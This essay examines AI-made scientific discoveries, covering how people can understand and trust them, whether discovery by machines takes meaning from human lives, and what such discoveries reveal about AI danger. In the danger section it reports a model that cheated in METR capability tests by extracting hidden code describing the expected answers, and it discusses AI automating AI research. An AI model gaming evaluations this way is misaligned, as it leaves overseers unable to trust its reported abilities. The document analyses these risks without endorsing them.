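Physicists have learned more from machines, but have had to work harder for it. In 2016 Mario Krenn and colleagues in Vienna introduced Melvin, a program that designs quantum experiments by trying combinations of optical parts. One of its designs puzzled them until they saw that it made the light paths from different crystals overlap, so that nobody could tell which crystal a photon had come from. Other physicists had used the same trick for another purpose in 1991. Krenn and his colleagues turned it into a general method that physicists can now use to design experiments without Melvin.

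Krenn later worked with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari on a program that designs detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. In 2025 they published 50 of its best designs. One design puzzled the physicists because it included a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before it reaches the detector. According to Quanta Magazine, they took months to work out that the ring reduces quantum noise by using principles that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier.

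At three months per design, one physicist would need more than 12 years to understand all 50. A large field could share the work, and experts analyzed OpenAI's zeta proof within two weeks. But companies can produce more findings by buying more computers, whereas training another physicist takes many years. If findings keep arriving faster than people can absorb them, scientists will be like those in Chiang's story, who spend their careers deciphering work that others have already moved beyond.

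AI systems can speed this up by writing explanations, as they did for Rubinstein, but a clear explanation may differ from the proof that the computer checked. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. A reader who knew that Lean had verified the theorem could spend months studying the written proof and learn an argument that Lean had never checked.

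### Trusting machines and trusting experts

People who cannot follow a machine's reasons lose a chance to catch its mistakes early, as well as the intellectual satisfaction of understanding. Suppose a water company asks an AI system how much of a certain chemical is safe to drink. If people can follow its reasons, a resident might notice that all the evidence comes from adults and object before the company changes the supply. If nobody can, she has to trust the system and has no grounds to object until children fall ill.

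She still has the right to complain, but she cannot influence the decision while it is open. This is a small case of what Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment. Judging a system by its results works well enough for weather forecasts, because everyone finds out the next day whether it rained, but it works badly when the harm takes 20 years to appear or nobody can undo it.

People already rely on knowledge they can't check themselves. Drivers cross bridges without checking the engineers' calculations, and most patients couldn't assess the evidence for their own medicine. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it is often rational to believe what one cannot check. He gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced all of the evidence alone.

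Relying on a machine is different from relying on an engineer if no person understands the machine's reasons. A driver who doubts that a bridge is safe can ask a second engineer to check the first one's assumptions. The two engineers may work for rival firms, and both have reason to be careful, since either could lose a licence over a bad mistake and both probably drive over bridges themselves. A few companies train the leading AI systems, and copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors, so agreement among a thousand copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand engineers.

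One advantage of machines is that an AI system can repeat a calculation 10,000 times overnight with slightly different assumptions, which nobody could ask an engineer to do. People can also sometimes accept a machine's result without trusting the machine. Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland of MIT both used Claude to run their checks on the Riemann proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* lists Sutherland's checks (Sutherland, 2026). Claude had helped to write the proof, but other people wrote the checkers, and anyone who suspects Claude of misreporting the results can run them without it.

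The water company has no equivalent of Lean. It could get a second opinion from a rival company's system, but both may have learned from the same studies of adults. It could also run a trial that includes children, but that might take years and would expose some of the children to the risk the resident was worried about.

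## Does life lose meaning if people are no longer needed for discovery?

Suppose a water company's AI system is always right and explains its reasons so well that every resident can follow them. Nobody falls ill from the water or has to take the system's answers on trust. The chemists who used to study drinking water may still feel they have lost something, though it is less clear whether they have.

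The question is easier to answer for one person than for humanity. Ines, an imaginary mathematician, has spent six years trying to prove a conjecture about knots. In that time she has found several partial results and taught two students. Last night a machine proved the conjecture from a single prompt. The proof is correct, and nobody outside mathematics will ever use it. Ines has a permanent job and enough money, so any loss she suffered was not financial.

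### The argument from lost discovery

Lederman grew up in a home where scientists were heroes, and he came to feel that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. He describes how a pessimist could build an argument on that feeling:

1. Making a worthwhile discovery is good in itself, whatever comes of it.
2. Only one discoverer can be first.
3. Machines will be first to every worthwhile discovery that remains.
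4. People will therefore lose a good that nothing can replace.

He illustrates the second premise with the race to the South Pole. Roald Amundsen reached it in December 1911. Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month later, after hauling his sleds much of the way by hand, and was devastated to get there "without the reward of priority".

Novelty alone doesn't make a discovery worthwhile. Anyone can discover a new truth by multiplying two random 50-digit numbers, since probably nobody has worked out that product before, but the result is worthless. So even though mathematics is infinite, people may still run out of worthwhile discoveries to make. There will always be theorems that no machine has proved, but they may be about as interesting as that product.

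The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a loss can be permanent and still be small. A family that loses a grandmother's soup recipe may never taste that soup again, but it still eats well. The pessimist still has to show that life without discovery would be much worse.

In *The Real Threat of AI*, Kreuder (2022) tries to show this with a thought experiment called Underwhelming Utopia. People there have ended scarcity, cured every disease, explored the whole universe and completed a unified theory of science, and AI has already produced any artwork that would have been new. Kreuder thinks they lack purpose because everything worth doing has been done. He compares their world to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users pleasant illusions for life. Most people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that pleasure isn't all that matters. But people in the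 utopia have real friends and real knowledge, so someone could refuse the machine and still choose the utopia. They also still have worthwhile things to do, such as bringing up each new generation of children.

### What the penicillin case shows

Lederman rejects the first premise. He now thinks discoveries matter because they bring the discoverer joy, increase understanding, or solve a practical problem. He asks readers to imagine learning that an alien discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming did. Nobody would think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because his discovery relieved a great deal of human suffering that the alien's had not.

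A milder version of this case has already happened. In 1897 Ernest Duchesne, a French medical student, described how a related mould could protect animals from infection. Hardly anybody noticed, and few people think less of Fleming because of Duchesne's earlier work.

If an alien had discovered penicillin before Fleming but kept it secret, Fleming would still have been the first person on Earth to find it, he would still have found it for himself, and patients would still have owed their recovery partly to him. If the alien had instead broadcast the recipe to every hospital a week before Fleming looked at his dish, Fleming would have lost his place in the history of penicillin. Machines are more like the second alien, because their owners publish the results.

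Lederman could answer that the broadcast deprives Fleming of a chance to help patients, and that helping people is a separate good. That answer works for penicillin but not for a theorem about knots that helps nobody.

A fairer test compares two weeks. In the first, Ines proves her conjecture on Monday, a day before the machine would have. In the second, the machine proves it on Monday, and Ines finishes her proof on Tuesday without knowing about the machine's. Her joy and understanding are the same in both weeks, and mathematicians have the same theorem by Wednesday. Yet many people would prefer the first week for her, even if she never found out about the machine.

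In the first week, mathematicians know the theorem because of her. This is authorship, which isn't quite the same as being first. A large impact can't be the reason people prefer that week, since she gave mathematics the theorem only a day early. Lederman's own defence of Fleming relies on authorship, because he says that Fleming is the one who relieved the suffering.

The penicillin case shows that an unknown earlier discoverer takes nothing from a later one, but it doesn't show that authorship has no value. Lederman might reply that people prefer the first week only because science has always given its prizes to whoever makes a discovery first, and that the preference would end if the prizes did. He may be right, but the penicillin case can't prove it.

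In *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?*, Thomas describes how much people want to be the ones who achieve something. In his example, Andy and Beth each have a plan that would cure cancer, but there is only enough money to fund one. Beth just wants a cure, so she doesn't mind who gets the money. Andy wants a meaningful life, so he wants the money himself, even if Beth's cure would be cheaper and more effective. Thomas concludes that the desire for a meaningful life is self-interested. He suggests that it comes from a fear of vanishing without a trace, which people ease by leaving something of themselves behind.

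Wanting to be the author doesn't prove that authorship is valuable, and Andy's version of the desire is unattractive because patients would suffer for it. If Thomas is right about where the desire comes from, Ines can satisfy it in other ways, such as through her two students, who may outlive her by 40 years and teach students of their own.

### Being the best and being the author

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that a task doesn't become meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. Amodei enjoys trying to cycle up a mountain faster, and doesn't care that someone else is much better at it. He thinks that meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on a hard project of their own.

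This argument is convincing for cycling, because a faster cyclist doesn't stop anyone else from climbing the mountain. But once someone solves an open problem, nobody else can be the first to solve it. The five-hundredth-best knot theorist can prove new theorems today only because the best ones are busy with other problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release, so AI can work on the easier problems too instead of leaving them to people.

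*Does meaning require authorship?*, a short reply to Amodei's essay, objects that many people find meaning in "being a cause, not just enjoying the results". Scientists hope to make discoveries themselves, doctors to cure their own patients, and teachers to influence the children they teach. If machines did these things better, people would still have plenty to do, but they might only watch history instead of shaping it.

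How serious this loss is depends on how many people a life must affect to be meaningful. If a meaningful life had to change history, almost nobody would ever have had one. If it only has to make a difference to somebody, Ines still has her students, and most people have family or friends. The loss is greatest for people who built their lives around contributing to humanity as a whole, as many scientists have but few other people do.

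### Being needed

Lederman values work that meets other people's needs, so he concedes that a world where machines met every significant need would have lost something. But he denies that it would be worse overall, partly because so much work is bad. His example is Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who couldn't find a job that left him time for himself. Luo gave up looking, cycled to Tibet and back, and in 2021 wrote a viral post called "Lying Flat is Justice".

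Lederman also thinks it would be narcissistic to mourn the end of disease because it deprived you of the chance to be a hero. This is unfair to some mourners, since a retired firefighter can miss being useful and still be glad that fewer houses burn down. But it is a good objection to anyone who thinks the world would be worse overall without disease. Such a person has to believe that the good of curing people outweighs the harm of their being ill, which would make it worth keeping a disease going for the sake of the doctors.

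That objection is weaker when the need is small. Bostrom has suggested that if a robot were more patient with a child than the child's parents, loving parents might have to step aside. Lederman is unsure. A toddler who waits while her father fumbles with her shoelaces suffers very little, and his help may matter more than getting them tied faster.

The father also matters to her as a particular person. Any competent surgeon can treat a broken leg, but someone whose mother has died may want one particular friend at the funeral. Arena Magazine describes Bostrom's related idea of the "gift of purpose", in which a friend gives you something to do by needing you personally to do it.

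Machines may erode this kind of need too. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, host Spencer Greenberg told Bostrom about a friend who still preferred to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI. She didn't prefer every friend to the AI, and Greenberg wondered whether she would still prefer him the following year.

Ines was never needed much as a researcher, so she had little to lose. Nobody needed her theorem, and her students still need her. A medical researcher whose problem was solved by a machine would lose more, but would also have more reason to celebrate, because people needed the solution.

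Lederman's verdict applies only to the best case. When a reader objected that people might worry more about food, shelter and health care, Lederman agreed that sharing the gains was the more important practical question. If a few owners kept most of the gains, as some critics of gradual disempowerment fear, people could lose the good of being needed and get little in return.

### Following a shared project

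Lederman most dreads losing touch with what others are doing. He feels closest to Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, who fears that even a gentle superintelligence would be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". Lederman describes his own work as a backwater and can't follow every detail of what the leading thinkers do, but he understands enough to feel part of a joint effort to advance knowledge. He wouldn't feel part of an effort he couldn't understand at all.

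Understanding science can be worthwhile for a person who makes no discoveries and isn't needed. A retired astronomer who keeps up with the journals still has that understanding, while a technician who runs a machine all day without understanding its output may not, even if his work is essential to the laboratory. Losing this understanding would also affect many more people than losing the chance to make discoveries, since far more people follow science than contribute to it.

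Feeling part of a project takes some understanding, but perhaps not much. Millions of people enjoyed the first picture of a black hole without being able to solve Einstein's equations. People might understand more science than they do now if machines are good at explaining their findings, but they will understand less if most findings are like the Riemann proof, which even its human co-discoverer couldn't fully follow when he released it.

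People also have to regard the project as theirs. If aliens sent us their physics textbooks, we might learn a lot, but it would be odd to feel that we had taken part in the work. People built AI systems, though, and trained them on centuries of human writing. Someone who thinks of a model as a kind of telescope could be proud of what it finds. Josephine Yu, who had felt part of a human conversation thousands of years long, evidently doesn't see it that way.

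Lederman still thinks that love, friendship and new works of art would more than make up for what people lost. But although he tries to show that the loss of discovery would be small, he doesn't try to show this for the loss of a shared project. That loss may also be harder to make up for, because a person who loses a job can find a hobby, but a private hobby doesn't connect them to what humanity as a whole is trying to do.

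How Ines feels will depend a lot on the proof. She may feel that she helped to solve the problem if the proof is 20 pages long and uses one of her partial results, but that the subject has gone on without her if it is millions of lines of code.

### What Ines lost last night

Philosophers disagree about what Ines has lost, partly because they disagree about what gives a life meaning. Wolf (2007) argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* that meaning comes from loving things that are worthy of love and engaging with them actively. People often act for the sake of something they love, which neither self-interest nor duty explains. For example, Wolf struggles over a philosophy article because she wants the argument to be sound, even when she would be happier if she stopped.

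By this standard, Ines has done well. She loves mathematics, it deserves her love, and she has worked hard on it for six years. If she loves it for its own sake, last night brought some good news, because mathematics has a new answer. But Wolf also thinks a project has to succeed to some extent. In *The Meanings of Lives*, which an MIT OpenCourseWare handout discusses, she considers a scientist whose work becomes useless because someone else announces the same breakthrough a few weeks before he would have reached it. She counts his life among those whose central project turns out to be bankrupt.

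So Wolf's verdict depends on what Ines's project was. It failed last night if her aim was to prove the conjecture, but if she was trying to understand knots, her partial results and her teaching are successes that the machine hasn't diminished.

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm focus more on what Ines can claim as her own. They argue that automation can open an "achievement gap", in which people contribute less and less to producing valuable results. They say the greatness of an achievement depends on the value of the result, how far the person's own actions rather than luck brought it about, how much effort and sacrifice it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. Ines voluntarily gave six years to a valuable result, but she didn't bring it about. The theorem is therefore not her achievement, though her partial results are.

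Nyholm told Big Think that the next stage worries him too. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Aja Huang placed the stones for it, and nobody thought of him as the new champion. Huang was one of AlphaGo's programmers and a strong amateur player, but placing the stones required neither skill. If Ines types in the prompt for her next problem, she will be in much the same position.

Nyholm also distinguishes the value of an outcome, such as a finished proof, from the value of the process, such as struggling with a problem and finding something unexpected. Ines lost an outcome to the machine last night but had already had six years of the process, whereas a student who starts by asking the machine will miss both.

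Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes the claim that automation may open some achievement gaps from the stronger claim that it leaves workers with less achievement overall. Ines's case supports only the weaker claim, since she might use the machine to attempt something she would never have dared to try alone.

Danaher himself argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that paid work is "bad for most people most of the time" and that people should try to hasten its end. Scripter explains that, in Danaher's view, paid jobs come with rigid hierarchies and little freedom, while people can find excellence, community, status and a chance to contribute in voluntary activities, which they would do more of if they didn't have to earn a living.

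Danaher might not fully reassure Ines, because he also fears that AI could cut people off from whole areas of meaning, especially moral and intellectual ones. Someone freed from a dull warehouse job by a machine could spend the extra time searching for truth, but a machine that took over that search would remove one of the better uses of that time.

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) considers a "post-instrumental" world, where nobody needs human effort for discovery or any other practical purpose. People wouldn't even need to exercise to keep fit if a pill did it better. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Bostrom compared practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. Someone who no longer has to earn money, brush their teeth or finish a proof may have nothing to give their life structure.

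The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against this kind of futility. On Clearer Thinking, he described a good life made of similar parts. He started with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily. He then added what he calls experience texture, meaning the pleasure comes from something like contemplating beauty or understanding a truth. Last, he added artificial purpose, which people create by setting themselves goals.

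Ines has lost a purpose, in Bostrom's terms, but she could have most of these goods within days. She can read the proof, enjoy it and choose something else to do. Bostrom admits that this would be a very different life, and that people might have to give up some of their values to live it.

### Proving it again

Ines has another option. She hasn't seen the machine's proof yet, so she could leave it unread and carry on looking for her own.

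Until last night, Ines was using the best method anyone had for settling her conjecture, but now the best method is to read the proof. If she refuses and spends the morning doing exactly what she did yesterday, Bernard Suits would say she has started playing a game. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts a rule against carrying it there, because without the rule there would be no golf. By refusing to read the proof, Ines also accepts an obstacle for the sake of the activity it makes possible.

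Suits didn't mean this as an insult, because he thought games would be the only thing left worth doing in a utopia where people had everything they needed. One of his characters, William Seeker, is a scientist in such a utopia. Computers there hold the answer to every scientific question, but Seeker can ignore the answers and solve the problems himself, as people do with crosswords.

The other philosophers would judge her second attempt differently.

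| View | Is it worth proving the conjecture again? |
|---|---|
| Games as chosen obstacles | Yes, and in utopia nothing else would be more worth doing |
| Life without paid work | Yes, if she does it freely, though it adds nothing to what people know |
| Achievement | Partly, because it takes real skill but she has chosen to make it hard |
| Artificial purpose | Yes, and more so if friends or a tradition give her a reason to do it |
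| Love of worthy things | Only if it brings her closer to something valuable outside herself |

Danaher and Nyholm hesitate because they think extra effort adds to an achievement only if it isn't arbitrary. Someone who runs a marathon in lead boots does something harder than an ordinary runner, but doesn't deserve more praise for it. It is debatable whether Ines's effort is arbitrary. Ignoring the proof gives her nothing that reading it couldn't, except perhaps a better understanding of why other approaches fail.

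Wolf and Suits disagree more sharply. Wolf says that endlessly solving crosswords or, worse, sudoku can't make a life meaningful, however much a person loves it. Another of her examples is a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand. But she doesn't object to games as such, because she thinks basketball has a value that doesn't depend on any one player's interest in it.

The difference may be that a basketball player takes part in a practice with standards, teammates and a history, while the copyist only repeats what is already on the page. Ines's second attempt would be more like the player's if she found a shorter argument and showed it to her students, because she would be contributing to mathematics. It would be closer to the copyist's if she worked alone and unknowingly reproduced the machine's proof line by line, though she would understand the theorem far better than he needs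 to understand Tolstoy.

Lederman offers Ines a reason that doesn't depend on games. He thinks some truths are good to understand even if someone else discovered them first, and Thurston thought understanding was the purpose of mathematics. On this view, Ines should choose whichever method teaches her more, whether that is searching for herself or reading the machine's proof and asking the machine questions.

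Suits doubted that people would be content with games. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which Seeker and others persuade people that they need to solve the old scientific problems again. They ban the computers, and eventually everybody forgets that science was a game. The Grasshopper fears that most people would think life hardly worth living if they believed they were only playing. If he is right, Ines could get all the value Suits promises and still be unable to enjoy it, because she knows she could just look up the answer.

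### The people who were raised to discover

Lederman's essay ends in grief, even though he thinks a world that doesn't need people's work could be better overall. He explains this by describing Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps. The villages have their own words for chestnuts at each stage of drying and cooking, and a name for every hundred yards of the path up to the summer pastures. Young people now drive up too fast to name the places, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. Older people mourn the dialects, but many wouldn't go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

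Grief of this kind needn't be a mistake. Scripter draws on Michael Cholbi's account, in which people grieve when they lose something they had built their identity around. Cholbi wrote about the deaths of other people, but Scripter applies the idea to careers. A commitment to a career is hard to replace, because people can't simply decide what to care about. Even if someone convinced Ines that gardening is as worthwhile as topology, she might still not want to garden.

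This may be why so many young mathematicians in the MIT survey had lost motivation. We can't tell from their answers whether discovery is valuable in itself, because people who had only learned to value it would have answered the same way.

Later generations might not feel any loss. The economist Daniel Susskind, whom Scripter quotes, suspects that people find meaning in whatever they spend most of their time doing, which is now work. Lederman gives the example of William Shanks, who calculated π by hand to 707 digits in 1873 and got almost 200 of them wrong. He also spent his mornings for years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers, which a machine could have produced in a day by the 1940s. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but doesn't grieve for calculation by hand, which hardly anyone now grows up wanting to do.

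But people can lose something without missing it. Wolf discusses a version of the Greek myth in which the gods take pity on Sisyphus, who must roll a stone uphill forever, and inject him with a drug that makes him love rolling stones. He is now perfectly content. Wolf thinks he may even be worse off than before, because the drug must either have deluded him about the value of stone rolling or made him too dull to notice its futility. If discovery is good in itself, Ines's granddaughter might likewise be happy without it and still have lost something.

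The granddaughter's life could still be much better than Sisyphus's. She might love her friends, play music and understand more mathematics than Ines did, and none of these is futile. Her contentment would be a reasonable response to a good life, even if it lacked one good that her grandmother had.

People have lost this sort of good before. Nobody can be the first to reach the South Pole any more, and few people think that everyone born since 1911 is worse off for it. But would-be explorers always had somewhere else to explore. One of Lederman's readers, a physicist who works on quantum computing, explores unmapped caves in his spare time and said he might do it full time if AI made him obsolete, at least until robots could explore them too. If machines took over every kind of discovery at about the same time, the earlier losses would be a poor guide to this one.

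The faster the change, the more people will feel the loss in their own lives. If research careers last 40 years and machines take over discovery gradually over the next 40, nearly all of today's researchers will have retired by the end, and students will have had time to choose something else. If the change takes five years, about seven-eighths of today's researchers will still be working when it ends. Most of them will be like Ines, with decades left to live and trained to want something they can no longer have.

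## Is autonomous discovery evidence of dangerous power?

The machine that beat Ines to her conjecture only proved a theorem about knots. Someone reading about it might still worry, but for a different reason than Ines. If a machine can do overnight what a good mathematician could not do in six years, it may be able to do other things as quickly, and some of them may be harmful.

How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do (its capability), what it tends to do (its propensity) and what it is connected to (its access). A locksmith can open most doors in town, but her neighbours don't worry because she doesn't want to rob them. A burglar in prison may have the skill and does want to rob them, but he can't reach their doors.

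A discovery is direct evidence of an AI system's capability, but weak evidence of how it will behave or what it has access to. A harmless system and a treacherous one would both produce a proof when asked. The proof would also look the same whether the system had followed its instructions or had stolen computing time from another company to finish. People have to read the record of how the system worked to find out which it did. Proving theorems requires access to little more than a library and somewhere to run programs, though the owner may have connected the system to much more.

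Tests of AI systems often cover only one of these. In September 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on difficult research tasks and noted that its summary did not try to assess the model's alignment (roughly, whether it aims at what people want). A capability test can also reveal propensity. When METR (2026) tried to measure the capability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's capability score depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

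### Planning over long tasks

Research that takes days requires a system to keep pursuing a goal, divide it into parts, notice when an approach has failed and try another. A large fraud requires the same abilities, so a system that can complete a long proof might also be able to carry out a prolonged crime.

METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the best-known measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. A model that nearly always completes five-minute tasks, completes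 about half of two-hour tasks and rarely completes a day's work has a time horizon of two hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that time horizons on tasks with checkable answers are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and recent ones can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

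The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

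Results on tidy test tasks may also overstate the models' abilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. According to Faisal, the estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart to the same success rate were 33 and 41 times as high, respectively.

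It is also unclear how much planning the discoveries of 2026 required. METR's horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, not by how long the machine works. A machine might take three hours to prove a theorem that would take a person a year, because it has read nearly everything and tries ideas quickly. That would be little evidence that it could carry a plan through a year of setbacks. METR also treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It treats searching a huge number of candidates for a few useful ones the same way, because many workers could share the search. The discovery of the CRISPR-like enzyme among DNA sequences looks more like this kind of search than a long task. The Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence of planning, since agents built on one another's results for days, but OpenAI's staff helped coordinate the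 work.

A crime usually depends on how other people react, so it calls for judgment, which models are weaker at. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its staff to use, and the staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving here too. Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, a year after rating every model clearly below it. There were only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast the improvement will continue.

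The discoveries show that machines can keep working on a hard problem until they solve it, which few people expected five years ago. It is still uncertain how far that ability extends beyond problems with clear answers.

### AI that does AI research

Unlike a proof about knots, a better way to train language models makes the next model more capable, and that model may find an even better way. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this loop, and AI companies already run part of it.

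In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge the results and decide what to deploy. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the company's agents could finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

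Outsiders have also tried to measure AI's effect on the pace of research. From August to October, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which implies that without AI's help Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times the old pace.

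The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, so readers cannot check it.

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met this definition. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without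 needing people, less than a year away.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson, the sceptic about gradual disempowerment, finds strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Better models supply more research labour, but that labour may not produce much more research if every experiment has to wait for scarce computing power. The twofold speedup suggests that computing power is not yet a severe limit, though Davidson thinks it could become one later.

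The speedup adds to the danger partly because it leaves less time for testing. Suppose researchers need three months to find out whether a new model has harmful tendencies. If a company builds a model every six months, they can finish testing each one before it helps build the next, but they can't if the company builds one every two months.

METR assessed the models' capability separately from their danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

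### Findings that are dangerous in anyone's hands

Some discoveries might be dangerous even if the machine that made them is harmless. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, proposed in 2019, holds roughly that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually discover something that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing its use. Bostrom compared making discoveries to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball, which nobody has yet drawn, by default destroys the civilisation that draws it.

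In *ASI existential risk*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, Nielsen (2025), a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks people argue too much about whether machines will escape human control. Nielsen sees a deeper problem in the power that such machines confer, whether people or machines use it. A machine that investigates nature will find dangerous truths close to useful ones, just as quantum mechanics contributed to both modern medicine and nuclear weapons. The dangerous truths could include a "recipe for ruin", Nielsen's term for a cheap and easy way to end humanity. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone else can remove the safeguards or build a model without them.

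If Nielsen is right, the speed of discovery is itself a risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one discovery in 100,000 is a black ball. At 100 discoveries a year, the chance of drawing one in a given year is about 1 in 1,000. At 10,000 a year, it is nearly 1 in 10. Nobody knows whether the urn contains any black balls, and Nielsen admits he cannot prove it does. More discoveries also mean more vaccines and other defences, which could make a black ball survivable.

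The attack on HAWK is a mild example of a finding that could have been dangerous. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message really came from its stated sender. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The attack took 60 hours to find and cost about $100,000, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*.

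Nobody lost anything, because nobody was using HAWK yet. Its designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, still lists the finding as a possible hazard, in *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026). That seems reasonable, because many criminal gangs could afford $100,000, and if banks had already adopted HAWK and a gang had found the weakness first, it could have done a lot of harm.

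The researcher's instructions to the model, some of which Willison quotes, are evidence about its propensity to act on its own. The researcher complained that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and kept pressing for something new enough to publish. Much of the determination behind the discovery therefore came from a human. This should reassure people who fear that machines will pursue goals of their own, but not Nielsen, because a criminal could push a model just as hard.

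The best reply to Nielsen, which he discusses himself, is that people have usually dealt with the dangers of new technologies as they arose. The quick withdrawal of HAWK fits that pattern. Nielsen grants that this has worked for thousands of inventions, but doubts that institutions can keep up if discoveries come much faster. HAWK was also easy to withdraw because nobody was using it, and replacing a scheme already in millions of devices can take years.

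Scientists have sometimes stopped before making a dangerous discovery. Some had been working toward mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of life's usual molecules. In 2024 many of them publicly gave up the work after concluding that such bacteria might spread unchecked because immune systems would not recognise them. They had to foresee where their work was heading and be willing to stop, but people can't count on such foresight. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls an American bomb test in 1954 whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15.

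A person can also know a procedure without being able to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real biology laboratory for up to 39 sessions. Of these, 77 had access to language models from mid-2025, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with language models completed the core set of tasks, compared with five without, so the models made no significant difference.

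The trial is good evidence that a chatbot of that period could not turn a beginner into a competent biologist in a few weeks. It is weaker evidence about current models, because the ones it tested are now about a year and a half old. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also did not test experts, who might gain more because they already have the practical skills.

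### Skill without power

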